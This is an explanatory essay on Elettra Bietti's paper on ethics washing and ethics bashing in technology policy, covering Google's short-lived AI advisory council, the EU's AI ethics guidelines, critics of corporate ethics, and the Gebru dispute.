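# Elettra Bietti's "From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing" and the defense of ethics in AI

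## Bietti's paper and the dispute over company ethics

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), a paper on the place of ethics in technology policy, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues that technology companies adopted the word "ethics" to protect their reputations and keep regulators away, a practice that critics call ethics washing. She argues that many of those critics then dismissed ethics itself along with the misuse of the word, a mistake she calls ethics bashing.

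The paper appeared in the proceedings of FAT\* 2020, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, held in Barcelona that January. Bietti was then an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and is now at Northeastern University's law school. VentureBeat counted the paper among those that "had tongues wagging" at the conference. A longer version followed in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*.

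### The spread of company ethics

Bietti wrote at the end of a short boom in AI ethics. Ben Green, who edited the special issue, describes in its introduction how a series of scandals turned public opinion against the large technology firms. In 2018 journalists revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising, and that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyze drone footage through Project Maven. Many people in the industry and in universities blamed such harms on a lack of attention to ethics and tried to correct it. Green cites a count of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which two date from 2014 and sixteen from 2018.

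"Company ethics" here means ethics work that a company sets up or pays for, including but not limited to publishing principles. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, the AI laboratory DeepMind and the police-equipment maker Axon set up ethics teams or advisory boards. In 2016, Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit to develop good practice. Apple hired the philosopher Joshua Cohen, and Facebook paid for an AI ethics research center at the Technical University of Munich.

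Researchers who talked to people doing ethics work in technology companies had concerns about it. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, found that Silicon Valley's commitment to ethics risked being absorbed into older commitments, such as faith in markets and in technical fixes for social problems. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, drew on fieldwork in and around technology firms between 2014 and 2019. They report that the bigger firms regarded data ethics as a kind of insurance against public panic, and that some people valued ethical discussion because it let the digital economy run without interruption from law.

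### Where the charge of ethics washing came from

Bietti takes the term "ethics washing" from Ben Wagner's four-page essay *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018). Wagner credits it in a footnote to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on May 29, 2018. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", its environmental counterpart. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, writes that most people now know the term "ethics washing".

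Wagner criticized policymakers as much as companies. In Wagner's view, everyone agreed that something must be done about technology, but few knew what, and ethics was an easy option that committed nobody to anything. Wagner wrote that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation.'" In one example, a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government because DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

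Wagner's other example was the European Commission, which planned to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, which raises the question of why it should not simply be enforced. Wagner argued that rewriting rights as ethical guidance turns them into "potential" rights, because a victim cannot go to court if a company violates them.

None of this amounts to a rejection of ethics. Wagner thought that the soft option did an injustice to people who think hard about ethical frameworks, and proposed six minimum tests for telling serious efforts from thin ones:

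- outsiders take part early and regularly;
- someone independent has oversight;
- the reasons for decisions are open to view;
- the list of standards is stable, and its authors can justify what they chose;
- ethics does not stand in for fundamental rights;
- the company states how its promises relate to existing law, and what happens when they conflict.

### Google's advisory council

The case that opens Bietti's 2021 article is a council that lasted nine days. On March 26, 2019, Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC. Kent Walker was Google's head of global affairs. The council had eight members and was to meet four times during 2019, starting in April, to consider hard questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine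 learning. (Bietti's 2021 article and the reference list of the 2020 paper both date the announcement to May 26, which cannot be right, since Google had closed the council by then.)

Two of the appointments drew protest. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, a company that developed autonomous systems for the defense industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against Project Maven. Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, drew more anger. In an open letter published on April 1, employees described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). One employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review, in *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019), that when AI fails, it fails the groups that Heritage's policies already aim to harm. Some systems had misidentified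 transgender people.

Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had already turned down a seat on Google's council on March 30. By the evening of April 1, 855 Google employees and 143 outsiders had signed the letter. Bietti puts the final number of employee signatures at 2,556. On April 4, Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would start over.

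The episode is limited evidence about company ethics. Google shut down the council so early that nobody can know whether its advice would have changed a product. The employees' letter was mainly about who sat on the council, and a better choice of members might have satisfied many who signed. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* later collected the views of a dozen experts, and the question of power came up more directly there. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a body with authority to say no to projects. The philosopher Evan Selinger warned that without real powers and public accountability such a board becomes a cog in an "ethics-washing machine". Bietti agrees with them that a diverse board is not enough if its decisions cannot constrain what Google does for profit.

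The protesters had not given up on ethics. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who had campaigned against the council, praised colleagues for demanding "tech ethics that center justice, not ethics-washing" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2019). Bietti drew a similar distinction a few months later.

### The European Commission's expert group

Public bodies faced the same accusation. In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group's first task was to draft the ethics guidelines that Wagner had found confusing. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies and four were experts in ethics. With the lobbying associations included, industry held half the seats, according to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*.

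One of the four was the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they had a list that included researching autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and concealing from people that they are dealing with an AI system. The final guidelines, which the group presented on April 8, 2019, use neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". They refer instead to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

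Bietti, citing Taylor and Dencik, quotes corporate members as ordering both terms out of the text. Taylor and Dencik's source is Metzinger, who told the European Parliament that industry participants had said "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document any more". The quotation is therefore one participant's recollection of what his opponents said, and Bietti reports it at third hand. Another member's account partly supports its substance. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organizations in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association Digitaleurope, had got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them, but she praised the result as a breakthrough by a very diverse group in a public statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019).

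One cut followed pressure from academics rather than industry. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to resign over a passage on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people, and it was then reduced to a footnote. Floridi had also been the only philosopher on Google's council.

In slides for the European Parliament (2019), Metzinger defined ethics washing as organizing ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The expert group's record partly fits this definition. Work on its second task, recommendations for policy and law, stopped in November 2018 so that the ethics guidelines would be ready on time, and the delay suited companies that saw little need for new laws. Yet the guidelines did not end up replacing law. The European Commission later stated that their seven key requirements were guiding its next legislative steps on AI. In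 an op-ed excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject.

### Two mistakes with a common root

Bietti defines ethics washing as the use of ethical language as a façade that makes deregulation or self-regulation (a company or industry setting and enforcing its own rules) look acceptable. The 2021 article applies the term to more than boards and principles. It includes hiring moral philosophers who have little power over company policy, and adding features that nudge users to spend less time on an app without changing the risks built into it. Bietti's definition depends less on motive than Metzinger's, which is based on what the organizers of a debate are trying to do. Under Bietti's definition, an ethics program run by well-meaning people can still be too narrow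 and too opportunistic to count as ethics.

Ethics bashing is the dismissal of ethics itself, and Bietti describes two ways people arrive at it. They may confuse ethics with company ethics, and so reject the whole subject when a company's ethics board is discredited. Or they may set ethics against law, justice or politics, as though a society had to choose between them. Somebody who watched ATEAC collapse and concluded that ethics is public relations and that we need law instead would have done both. Bietti answers that nobody can criticize technology from a neutral position outside morality. This person is already making moral judgments by saying that a company misled the public or that the law ought to bind it.

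The paper's central claim is that both camps treat ethics only as a means to an end. This claim rests on an old philosophical distinction between instrumental value, which a thing has because of its results, and intrinsic value, which it has in itself. For example, when someone visits an elderly aunt every Sunday, the shopping gets done and the aunt has company, but the time they spend together is also valuable in itself. If the visitor is really after a place in the aunt's will, the shopping still gets done, but the visits lose much of what made them good. They will also probably stop if the aunt decides to leave her house to somebody else.

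Bietti argues that moral inquiry has both instrumental and intrinsic value. It can lead to better policies, and questioning one's own beliefs is worthwhile for those who take part. But the more that outside goals such as reputation or profit drive the inquiry, the less it is worth to society. Companies engaged in ethics washing use moral inquiry for such goals, and ethics bashers see this and conclude that moral inquiry itself is a sham.

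The comparison reflects worse on the company than on its critics. Many critics of company ethics argue only that ethics boards are poor tools for restraining Google, a position that requires no opinion on whether moral inquiry is valuable in itself. Bietti's objection applies only to critics who dismiss moral inquiry because the boards fail.

### What changed between the two versions

The 2021 article is eighteen pages long, up from ten in the 2020 paper. It covers newer events, above all Google's firing of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper she had co-written. Bietti kept the thesis but revised the diagnosis of ethics bashing, which Bietti traces to three misunderstandings in both abstracts.

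Only one of the three misunderstandings is the same in both versions, the belief that moral philosophy is "ivory tower" talk about problems that call for practical methods. In 2020 Bietti also objected to people who see philosophy as a rival to political representation and social organizing. The 2021 abstract adds law to that list, which extends the objection to the lawyers and human rights experts who wanted binding rules in place of ethics.

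The remaining misunderstanding also changed. In the 2020 abstract, people mistake ethics for a communications strategy used to cover up bad behavior. Explaining the difference between a press release and moral philosophy should correct that. In 2021, people see ethics as a formalistic method so open to abuse that it must be inherently flawed. This is a stronger objection than the one in the earlier paper, because someone who holds it may know that a company's ethics board is not moral philosophy and still think that philosophy invites such boards. Bietti had made the change by February 2021, when the new list appeared in the abstract of a talk for the University of Toronto.

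## Ethics bashing: the errors Bietti finds and the critics' replies

Bietti's 2021 article divides ethics bashing into three errors: setting ethics against law, treating it as a form of self-interested politics, and setting it against justice. She separately lists the complaint that philosophy is too abstract to help among criticisms she thinks deserve an answer. Most of the writers she cites do not make the three errors in the texts she cites, so her examples of the errors are less convincing than her arguments against them.

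### Ethics against law

Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, had earlier led the Commission's work on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Nemitz (2018), in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, asked which problems of AI can be "safely and with good conscience left to ethics" and which need laws, meaning enforceable rules that come out of a democratic process. Bietti thinks the question depends on a mistaken theory of law. Put as an argument, the mistake runs like this:

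1. What the law is depends only on institutional facts, such as what a parliament enacted.
2. What is right or wrong is a question of value, which no such fact can settle.
3. So law and ethics are separate practices, and we can hand each problem of AI to one or the other.

The first premise is legal positivism. Positivists often support it with David Hume's point that statements about what is do not by themselves tell us what ought to be. Bietti answers with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that nobody can say what the law is without making moral and political judgments. One of Dworkin's examples in *Law's Empire* is an 1889 New York case in which a young man poisoned his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The state's law on wills did not exclude murderers, but the court still denied his claim, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own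 wrong. In Dworkin's view, the judges needed moral judgment to work out what the law already required. If Dworkin is right, nobody can interpret a law about AI without doing some ethics.

But Nemitz does not seem to need the first premise. He relies on a constitutional principle he calls "essentiality", under which parliament must legislate on anything that concerns fundamental rights or is important to the state. Ethics codes cannot replace such legislation, because they lack democratic legitimacy and nobody can enforce them. He argues that AI systems that process personal data need no new privacy law, because the GDPR already covers them, but that machines that take part in political debate do need a new law, because no law obliged anyone to reveal that the speaker was a machine. A follower of Dworkin could accept all of this, since none of it depends on how judges find out what a law means.

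Nemitz's view of judges seems closer to Dworkin's than to that of the positivist Bietti describes. When engineers complain that laws are less precise than code, he replies that laws are for human beings who can reason, and that "wise judges" can interpret them as circumstances change. He calls ethics "a good thing" and says that ethical rules can be precursors of law. He also cites an article with "post-positivist law" in its title, but this is weak evidence because he cites it on another point.

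Positivism itself does not lead to the conclusion either. H. L. A. Hart, whose book *The Concept of Law* (1961) Bietti cites for the positivist view, thought that separating the question of what the law is from the question of whether it is good made it easier to criticize law morally. One can admit that a cruel statute is valid law and still say that it is too wicked to obey. Hart also accepted that the wording of a rule does not settle hard cases, and that judges then have to choose. He and Dworkin disagreed about whether a judge in such a case finds the law or makes it. Someone could take either side and still think that facial recognition needs a statute rather than an ethics board.

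Bietti is partly right, because Nemitz mostly describes ethics as whatever a company does beyond its legal duties, which leaves ethics little role in judging the law itself. But deciding what one may leave to ethics "with good conscience" is a moral decision, and Nemitz plainly treats it as one. Bietti wants critics to say that morality requires effective laws and outside checks on machine learning systems, which is very close to what Nemitz says. He uses "ethics" to mean codes and self-regulation, while she uses it to mean the reasoning that shows why these are not enough.

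Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer, is a better candidate for the charge of ethics bashing. Metcalf and colleagues report that at a 2018 symposium he said, half-jokingly, "I want to strangle ethics", because he found it "undefined and unaccountable" compared with human rights. But this was a single remark, and his objection was again about accountability.

### Whether law is any safer than ethics

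The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, writing in the same journal issue as Bietti, objects to the lawyers on different grounds, arguing that law is at least as open to capture by companies as ethics is. In Virginia, Amazon raised its political donations tenfold over four years, and lawmakers then passed a privacy bill that Amazon had drafted. In Washington State, Amazon's lobbyists got their own wording into a 2017 law on biometric data, so the law would have "little, if any, direct impact" on the company's services.

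Companies can also gain from obeying the law. In 2017 Uber faced several scandals, including allegations of sexual harassment and a criminal investigation into software that had hidden its cars from city officials. Its board hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate the workplace culture. Uber then adopted new rules and replaced its chief executive, and the public came to see it as a more mature company, but it kept its methods of squeezing profit from drivers. By dealing seriously with sexual harassment, which was illegal, Uber made its harsh but legal contracts with drivers look legitimate.

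Viljoen concludes that critics who call for regulation often misidentify the problem by describing the industry as lawless, when existing law (on contracts, trade secrets and commercial speech, for example) helped build the business models they object to. Nemitz, who writes of a "lawless Internet", is open to this criticism, although he notes that dominant companies may welcome binding rules because they are well placed to shape them. He could also reply that law has two advantages over a company's AI principles: voters can replace the people who passed a bad statute, and courts can enforce a good one against a company that dislikes it.

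So Nemitz can keep his reason for preferring law to voluntary codes, but he can't treat "pass a law" as a complete demand. Somebody still has to decide what the law should achieve and for whom, and that takes moral and political argument. Bietti therefore gets most of what she wanted from Dworkin without relying on a contested theory of what law is.

### Ethics as company politics

The next error is confusing ethics with company ethics. Companies do use the word "ethics" to serve their own interests. But this would show that ethics is just self-interested politics only if ethics were nothing more than what companies do with it, and Bietti denies that. Where she first describes this error, she cites a work by Metcalf, Moss and boyd and one by Ben Green.

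Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it their personal mission. Some of what they heard was bleak. One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". A research leader said that people will not follow an ethics process that is a roadblock and adds no value, because they do not have to. But the researchers do not conclude that ethics is a sham. They distinguish ethics as open-ended philosophical inquiry from ethics as a bureaucratic standard of professional behavior, much as Bietti does. They worry that companies will close off the open questions too early, and they end by asking how companies and scholars could find a better way of "doing ethics".

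Bietti's real disagreement with Metcalf and colleagues is about what ethics is for, though all of them think it has a purpose. Metcalf and colleagues borrow from the anthropologist Jarrett Zigon the idea that ethics begins when a way of life breaks down and ends when people can return to an improved everyday life that they no longer have to think about. Bietti objects that moral philosophers want people to keep examining their beliefs after the crisis is over.

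Bietti also discusses Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, who in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019) studied prominent public statements in favor of ethical AI. They used frame analysis, which examines what a text takes for granted and therefore what it leaves open for discussion. They found that the statements borrow the language of critics and fit it into a narrow picture, in which technology follows a set course and experts decide how to build it well. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* criticizes the statements for shutting out other visions. That criticism assumes a better discussion is possible, so it is hard to read it as an attack on moral inquiry. Bietti says that such critiques deserve to be taken seriously, and quotes this one without showing where it goes wrong.

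### Ethics against justice

The case for choosing justice over ethics can be put as follows:

1. Ethics is about the choices of individuals and the design of particular products.
2. The worst harms of technology come from structures, such as economic inequality and business models that depend on surveillance.
3. So people who want to prevent those harms should work for justice instead of ethics.

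Bietti accepts the second premise and denies the first. She argues that any meaningful account of ethics has to include structural inequality, the exploitation of workers and damage to the environment. Someone who says that a fair algorithm is no use inside an unjust police force is making a good ethical argument.

Bietti's evidence that people make this error is a debate at the 2019 Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, which she knows of from Metcalf and colleagues. They write that audience members called "ethics" and "fairness" potential "weasel words" and preferred "justice, liberation, and rights", but they do not name the speakers. We cannot tell from a few phrases in a feedback session whether those speakers rejected moral inquiry or were just tired of a word that companies had overused, so the debate is weak evidence for Bietti's claim that the error is common.

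Green comes closer. In their editorial for *Technology Ethics in Action*, he and Kathy Pham describe his article as advocating "an explicit embrace of politics instead of ethics". Yet in his introduction to the issue he calls moral philosophy "essential to studying and improving technology". Green holds that people in this debate disagree about what "ethics" means and who gets to define it, and that almost none of them are asking whether it is desirable to be ethical. In technology companies the word can mean moral justice, the company's values, legal risk or compliance with rules, so two people who call for more ethics may want different things.

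Green's historical example is the conference on genetic engineering that biologists held at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s. The organizers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants redefined what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss. Defining the ethical question this way let the biologists keep control of the answer, though people often remember the conference as a profession restraining itself for the public good.

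This matters because Bietti's reply is partly about words. In 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT, wrote that companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid binding restrictions. Some readers objected that this overlooked the many activists and scholars in the movement. Lilly Irani and Ruha Benjamin, both prominent critics of the industry, answered that AI ethics was not a movement and that many of these people did not describe their work as AI ethics. Bietti's view implies that they were doing ethics whatever they called it. Green worries that when others label both radical campaigners and a company's advisory board "tech ethics", the board gains some of the campaigners' credibility and the campaigners gain nothing.

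Bietti and Green can both be right, since Bietti is talking about what moral inquiry is and Green about the effects of using the word "ethics" in public. Bietti even grants that speaking of AI "ethics" rather than AI "politics" can help companies depoliticize the subject. The drawback of her answer is that if work that ignores structural injustice does not count as ethics, no failed ethics program can ever count against ethics. That protects moral philosophy from guilt by association, but it is less useful to an activist deciding whether to spend a year on an ethics committee or on organizing a union.

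### Too abstract to help

The "ivory tower" complaint assumes that philosophers work with general principles and simplified cases, while technology policy depends on details. Bietti names nobody who argues this, but she discusses an example that seems to support it.

The example is the Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at MIT. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose whom it should kill, for instance two pedestrians or three passengers. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions and hoped the totals could guide the rules for real cars. The scenes are versions of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In her version, the driver of a runaway tram can carry on and kill five people, or steer onto another track and kill one.

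Foot compared the driver with a judge who could prevent a deadly riot by having an innocent man executed. Most of us would let the driver steer but would not let the judge go ahead, although each would sacrifice one person to save several. Foot wanted to find the principle that explains the difference, whereas the Moral Machine counted people's answers. Its respondents were more likely to spare an executive than a homeless person, which is evidence of their preferences but does not give a carmaker any reason to follow them. Bietti also cites John Basl and Jeff Behrends, who argue that trolley cases do not carry over directly to policy on self-driving cars because they ignore how engineers develop machine learning systems. Much of such a car's behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules written for each kind of crash.

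Bietti concludes from this that we need more thought about what principles mean in a particular setting, not less philosophy. Her model is the work on privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, who asks whether a flow of information fits the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness, for example, has not agreed that an employer may know. The idea is abstract, but it gives an engineer or regulator something to check.

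That seems a fair answer to the charge of abstraction, but it doesn't address the worry that philosophy can draw attention away from more important questions. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, complain that the public was encouraged to puzzle over trolley problems when it could have been asking why Uber was allowed to run poorly developed self-driving cars on public roads. A good philosopher might well ask about Uber, but trolley problems are more fun to discuss, and they suit a company that would rather not discuss its license to use those roads.

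A similar difficulty is that philosophy is slow. Bietti admits this, and that it rarely suits an opinion piece or a quick policy fix, but she thinks slowness is healthy in an industry that liked to "move fast and break things". It would be if the industry slowed down too, but when a company keeps releasing products while its ethicists reflect, the delay benefits the company. Nemitz had this in mind when he called it "a move of genius" for companies to finance work on AI ethics.

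### Munn's "uselessness"

The title that sounds most like ethics bashing came out a year after Bietti's longer article. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that the many published lists of AI principles, more than 80 by one count, have failed to reduce the harms of AI. He gives three reasons:

- The principles are meaningless. Everyone can support "sustainability", including the oil and gas industry, which promotes its use of AI under that heading.
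- They are isolated, because the companies and university courses around them mostly ignore ethics.
- They are toothless, because nothing happens to a company that breaks them.

Munn supports this with studies of what developers do. In one, researchers told software engineers and students to consider their professional association's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference from a control group. In another, researchers interviewed people at five companies developing AI, who all said that ethics was important but that their own development practices did not take it into account.

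Munn's title bashes ethics, but his article calls only lists of principles useless. He says at the outset that he means ethics in the narrow sense of "a set of moral principles". He also complains that the industry is unethical and that engineers get too little training in ethics, which suggests that he values ethics more broadly. He recommends broader thinking about systems of oppression, along with narrower work on accuracy and auditing. Tech Policy Press, in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, likewise reports that Munn does not want technology to develop in an ethical vacuum. Bietti could fairly object that such titles encourage readers to reject moral inquiry along with the lists, and that thinking about oppression is itself moral inquiry.

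Bietti's defense of moral philosophy does not answer one of Munn's arguments, which is that in a "zero-sum world" work on principles takes money and people away from things that would do more good. Someone can value moral inquiry highly and still accept this argument. But it depends on where the money would otherwise go. If a company cut its ethics team and spent the savings on advertising, none of that money would go to audits.

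Wagner and Sylvie Delacroix, a scholar of law and ethics, also use the phrase "zero-sum", but they reject the view it describes. Wagner is himself a critic of companies, and his essay gave Bietti the term "ethics washing". Citing Bietti's 2020 paper, he and Delacroix argue that it would be a loss to defeat ethics washing while still believing that ethics and regulation compete for control. They understand ethics as the question "How should I / we live?", which people have to keep asking as they and their circumstances change. Law can stop powerful companies from narrowing the possible answers, and ethics can question the law in turn, as its "critical best friend".

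This contradicts Munn less directly than it seems to, because he is talking about budgets and they are talking about authority. Time spent drafting principles can't be spent on an audit, even if ethics and law don't conflict.

Delacroix and Wagner say more than Bietti about how ethics and regulation could work together. Their example is healthcare in the UK, where professional ethics and legal regulation have long developed side by side. A British doctor who seriously breaches professional standards can lose the right to practice. Computing's professional associations, as Green notes, have no meaningful way to punish members who violate their codes. Delacroix and Wagner therefore want professional institutions for people who work with data-intensive technologies, and they examine a Quebec bill that would have brought computing under the licensing rules for engineers.

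## Ethics as a way of reasoning, and its verdict on company ethics

Bietti defends ethics as a way of reasoning about policy, and she illustrates this with surveillance in her 2021 article in *Technology Ethics in Action*. Many people find it creepy when companies collect data about them, but a regulator can't work out what to do from that feeling alone. Bietti describes three objections to the practice, each supporting a different policy.

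Someone may object that surveillance stunts self-development, because people who fear that others will hold their actions against them censor themselves and miss out on valuable things. This person could accept some data collection, such as tracking that brings people personalized job offers, if it empowers them and everyone shares the benefits equally. Someone else may care most about harm, such as companies using the data to discriminate, and would want rules that reduce it. A third person may think that secret surveillance, or watching some people more than others, denies people equal respect, and would want to ban surveillance or cut it to a bare minimum.

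Suppose a recruitment site secretly tracks what people read on other websites and uses this to choose which jobs to show them. If the site shows women fewer well-paid jobs, an engineer may be able to correct that. The correction would satisfy the person who cares about harm but not the person who cares about respect, because the site would still be spying on everybody.

### Reflective equilibrium

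Bietti does not say which objection is the weightiest. She leaves people to work that out and points to a method that the political philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. People start with their judgments about what is right or wrong and look for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they change one of them. For example, someone might believe that surveillance is wrong only if it harms somebody, but also feel sure that a landlord who secretly films a tenant has wronged the tenant, even if nobody ever watches the film or finds out. They can add a principle about respect or decide that the landlord did nothing wrong. They keep adjusting until their principles and judgments fit together.

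The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method, which only makes a person's initial opinions consistent, from a wide version. In the wide version, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and findings from other fields. Psychology, for instance, matters to the objection about self-development because that objection depends on whether people censor themselves when they think someone is watching. Bietti wants the wide version because she thinks moral inquiry improves as people take more into account.

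Rawls also held that judgments should count only if the people making them are well informed and calm and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. The last condition supports Bietti's case against company ethics, since an in-house philosopher may lose their job for reaching a conclusion the company dislikes.

A common complaint about reflective equilibrium is that two people can follow it carefully and end up with different views. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that they should find where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision there. Readers can examine Bietti's verdict the same way. She begins by wanting both to welcome companies' interest in ethics and to criticize their opportunism. She grants that a business may promote itself, and that self-regulation can be good where a public agency is unlikely to be effective. She then argues that most company ethics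 is still morally defective, for three reasons.

### Little benefit to society

Her argument about instrumental value, the good that ethics work does through its results, has four steps:

1. Ethics work benefits society if it can change what a company does, above all when profit conflicts with the public interest.
2. The company decides what its ethicists work on, whether to keep paying them and what they may publish.
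3. Companies mostly use this control to protect their business.
4. So company ethics mostly benefits the company.

As evidence of control, Bietti notes that Apple had barred its philosopher Joshua Cohen from appearing in public since hiring him, and that Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. Her main example is Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell until late 2020. Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper she and several co-authors had written on the risks of large language models, including racial bias and environmental damage.

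Gebru and Google disagree about much of what happened. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' emails. Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper in advance and had heard only requests for updates from them for two months. She said a senior manager then ordered her to retract it by the following week, and she could learn the objections only through a confidential document, without knowing who had written them. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and had submitted it without waiting for the review. He also said that the paper ignored recent research on making such models more efficient and less biased.

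Gebru and Google also disagree about whether she resigned. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, such as naming everyone it had consulted about the paper, and Google accepted her resignation. She told Fortune (2020) that Google had fired her after she complained to colleagues about its record on diversity. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her vacation, and that Google cut off her email before she got back.

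Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021) that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Bietti writes that Google fired both Gebru and Mitchell for writing allegedly controversial papers and pushing for a more socially responsible approach to AI. Bietti's account takes one side in the dispute about Gebru and differs from the reason Google gave for dismissing Mitchell.

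The argument doesn't depend on Bietti's version of events, because even by Dean's account, he and a colleague decided that the paper was unfit to publish. Whatever its motives, Google therefore controlled what its ethicists could say about a technology central to its research. Its control was incomplete, since the paper still appeared at a conference in 2021. Dean also wrote that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru or her Google co-authors, and such research may help outsiders even when the company ignores it.

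Bietti contrasts this with IBM, which announced in June 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. She credits political pressure after the death of George Floyd in Minneapolis rather than IBM's internal ethics process. The timing supports her, and Amazon and Microsoft soon made similar announcements. But we can infer little from it about what went on inside IBM. Some employees may have wanted for years to end the sales, and the protests may have given them their chance.

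More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest about Gebru. The company later told staff that it would adjust its policies on diversity and research, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. Bietti thinks the public backlash may have done real good. If so, Gebru's position inside Google was part of the reason, since the same paper from an unknown academic would hardly have caused a scandal.

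### Inquiry with questions ruled out

A company's ethics team could be doing poor philosophy even if it does some good. Bietti argues that moral inquiry is valuable in itself only if the people doing it are committed to moral principle, and that this commitment requires them to question what their employer wants. In-house ethicists can question only so much, so their inquiry loses much of its intrinsic value.

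Bietti considers whether the problem with people who do ethics work for companies is that they do it for money or status, but she decides that the scope of their work matters more than their intentions. Many of them sincerely hope to improve the company. Suppose a facial recognition system identifies white people more accurately than Black people. An ethics board can recommend correcting it, and Bietti agrees that someone should. But a more accurate system can still do serious harm to Black people if the police use it unfairly, so the board also needs to ask whether the police should have it at all. If the company won't let the board ask, or the members avoid the question, Bietti thinks their inquiry "seems to lack substantive independent value".

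This goes too far if it means that paid or restricted inquiry can't find the truth. A chemist paid by a paint company can still discover that a pigment is poisonous. Universities also pay philosophers, some of whom want promotion. Limits on a discussion don't always spoil it either. A hospital ethics committee may spend an afternoon on one patient's treatment without discussing how the country funds hospitals, and its members may still reason well and learn something.

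Restrictions do change what the conclusions mean, though. The board in Bietti's example can correctly conclude that *if* the police are going to use the system, it should be equally accurate for everyone, but this doesn't show that they should use it. A company that advertises the board's approval without that condition is claiming more than the board found. And if a company publishes only the findings it likes, outsiders have less reason to trust any of them, including the true ones.

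Bietti's more modest claim, that philosophical inquiry reaches its full potential only when nobody restricts it, is easier to defend. It implies that in-house work still has value, though less than it could have. How much is lost depends on which questions the company rules out and why. A team that leaves police use to another body with the power to forbid it has divided up the work, but if nobody is allowed to consider police use, the most important question goes unanswered.

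### Making contested conduct look acceptable

Bietti's last argument applies even to ethics work that is sincere and useful:

1. The public is more willing to accept a company's conduct if an ethics body seems to have examined it.
2. A body set up by the company examines mainly the questions that the company gives it.
3. So its work can make people accept conduct that nobody has examined, and draw attention away from larger questions.

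Bietti's example is the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts whom Facebook, now Meta, chose to review its decisions about what users may post. The First Amendment makes it hard for the US government to regulate online speech, and supporters saw the Board as a way to restrain the company without a law. Bietti predicted in 2021 that the Board would serve Facebook more than its users. She thought it would shield the company from courts and legislators, and that the attention to individual posts would leave Facebook free to decide how its News Feed chooses what people see.

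The Board has proved far more substantial than Google's nine-day council. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, explains that the Board's rulings on particular posts are binding and that Meta must respond publicly to its wider recommendations but need not follow them. A trust funds the Board, and Meta cannot take back money it has committed if it dislikes a ruling.

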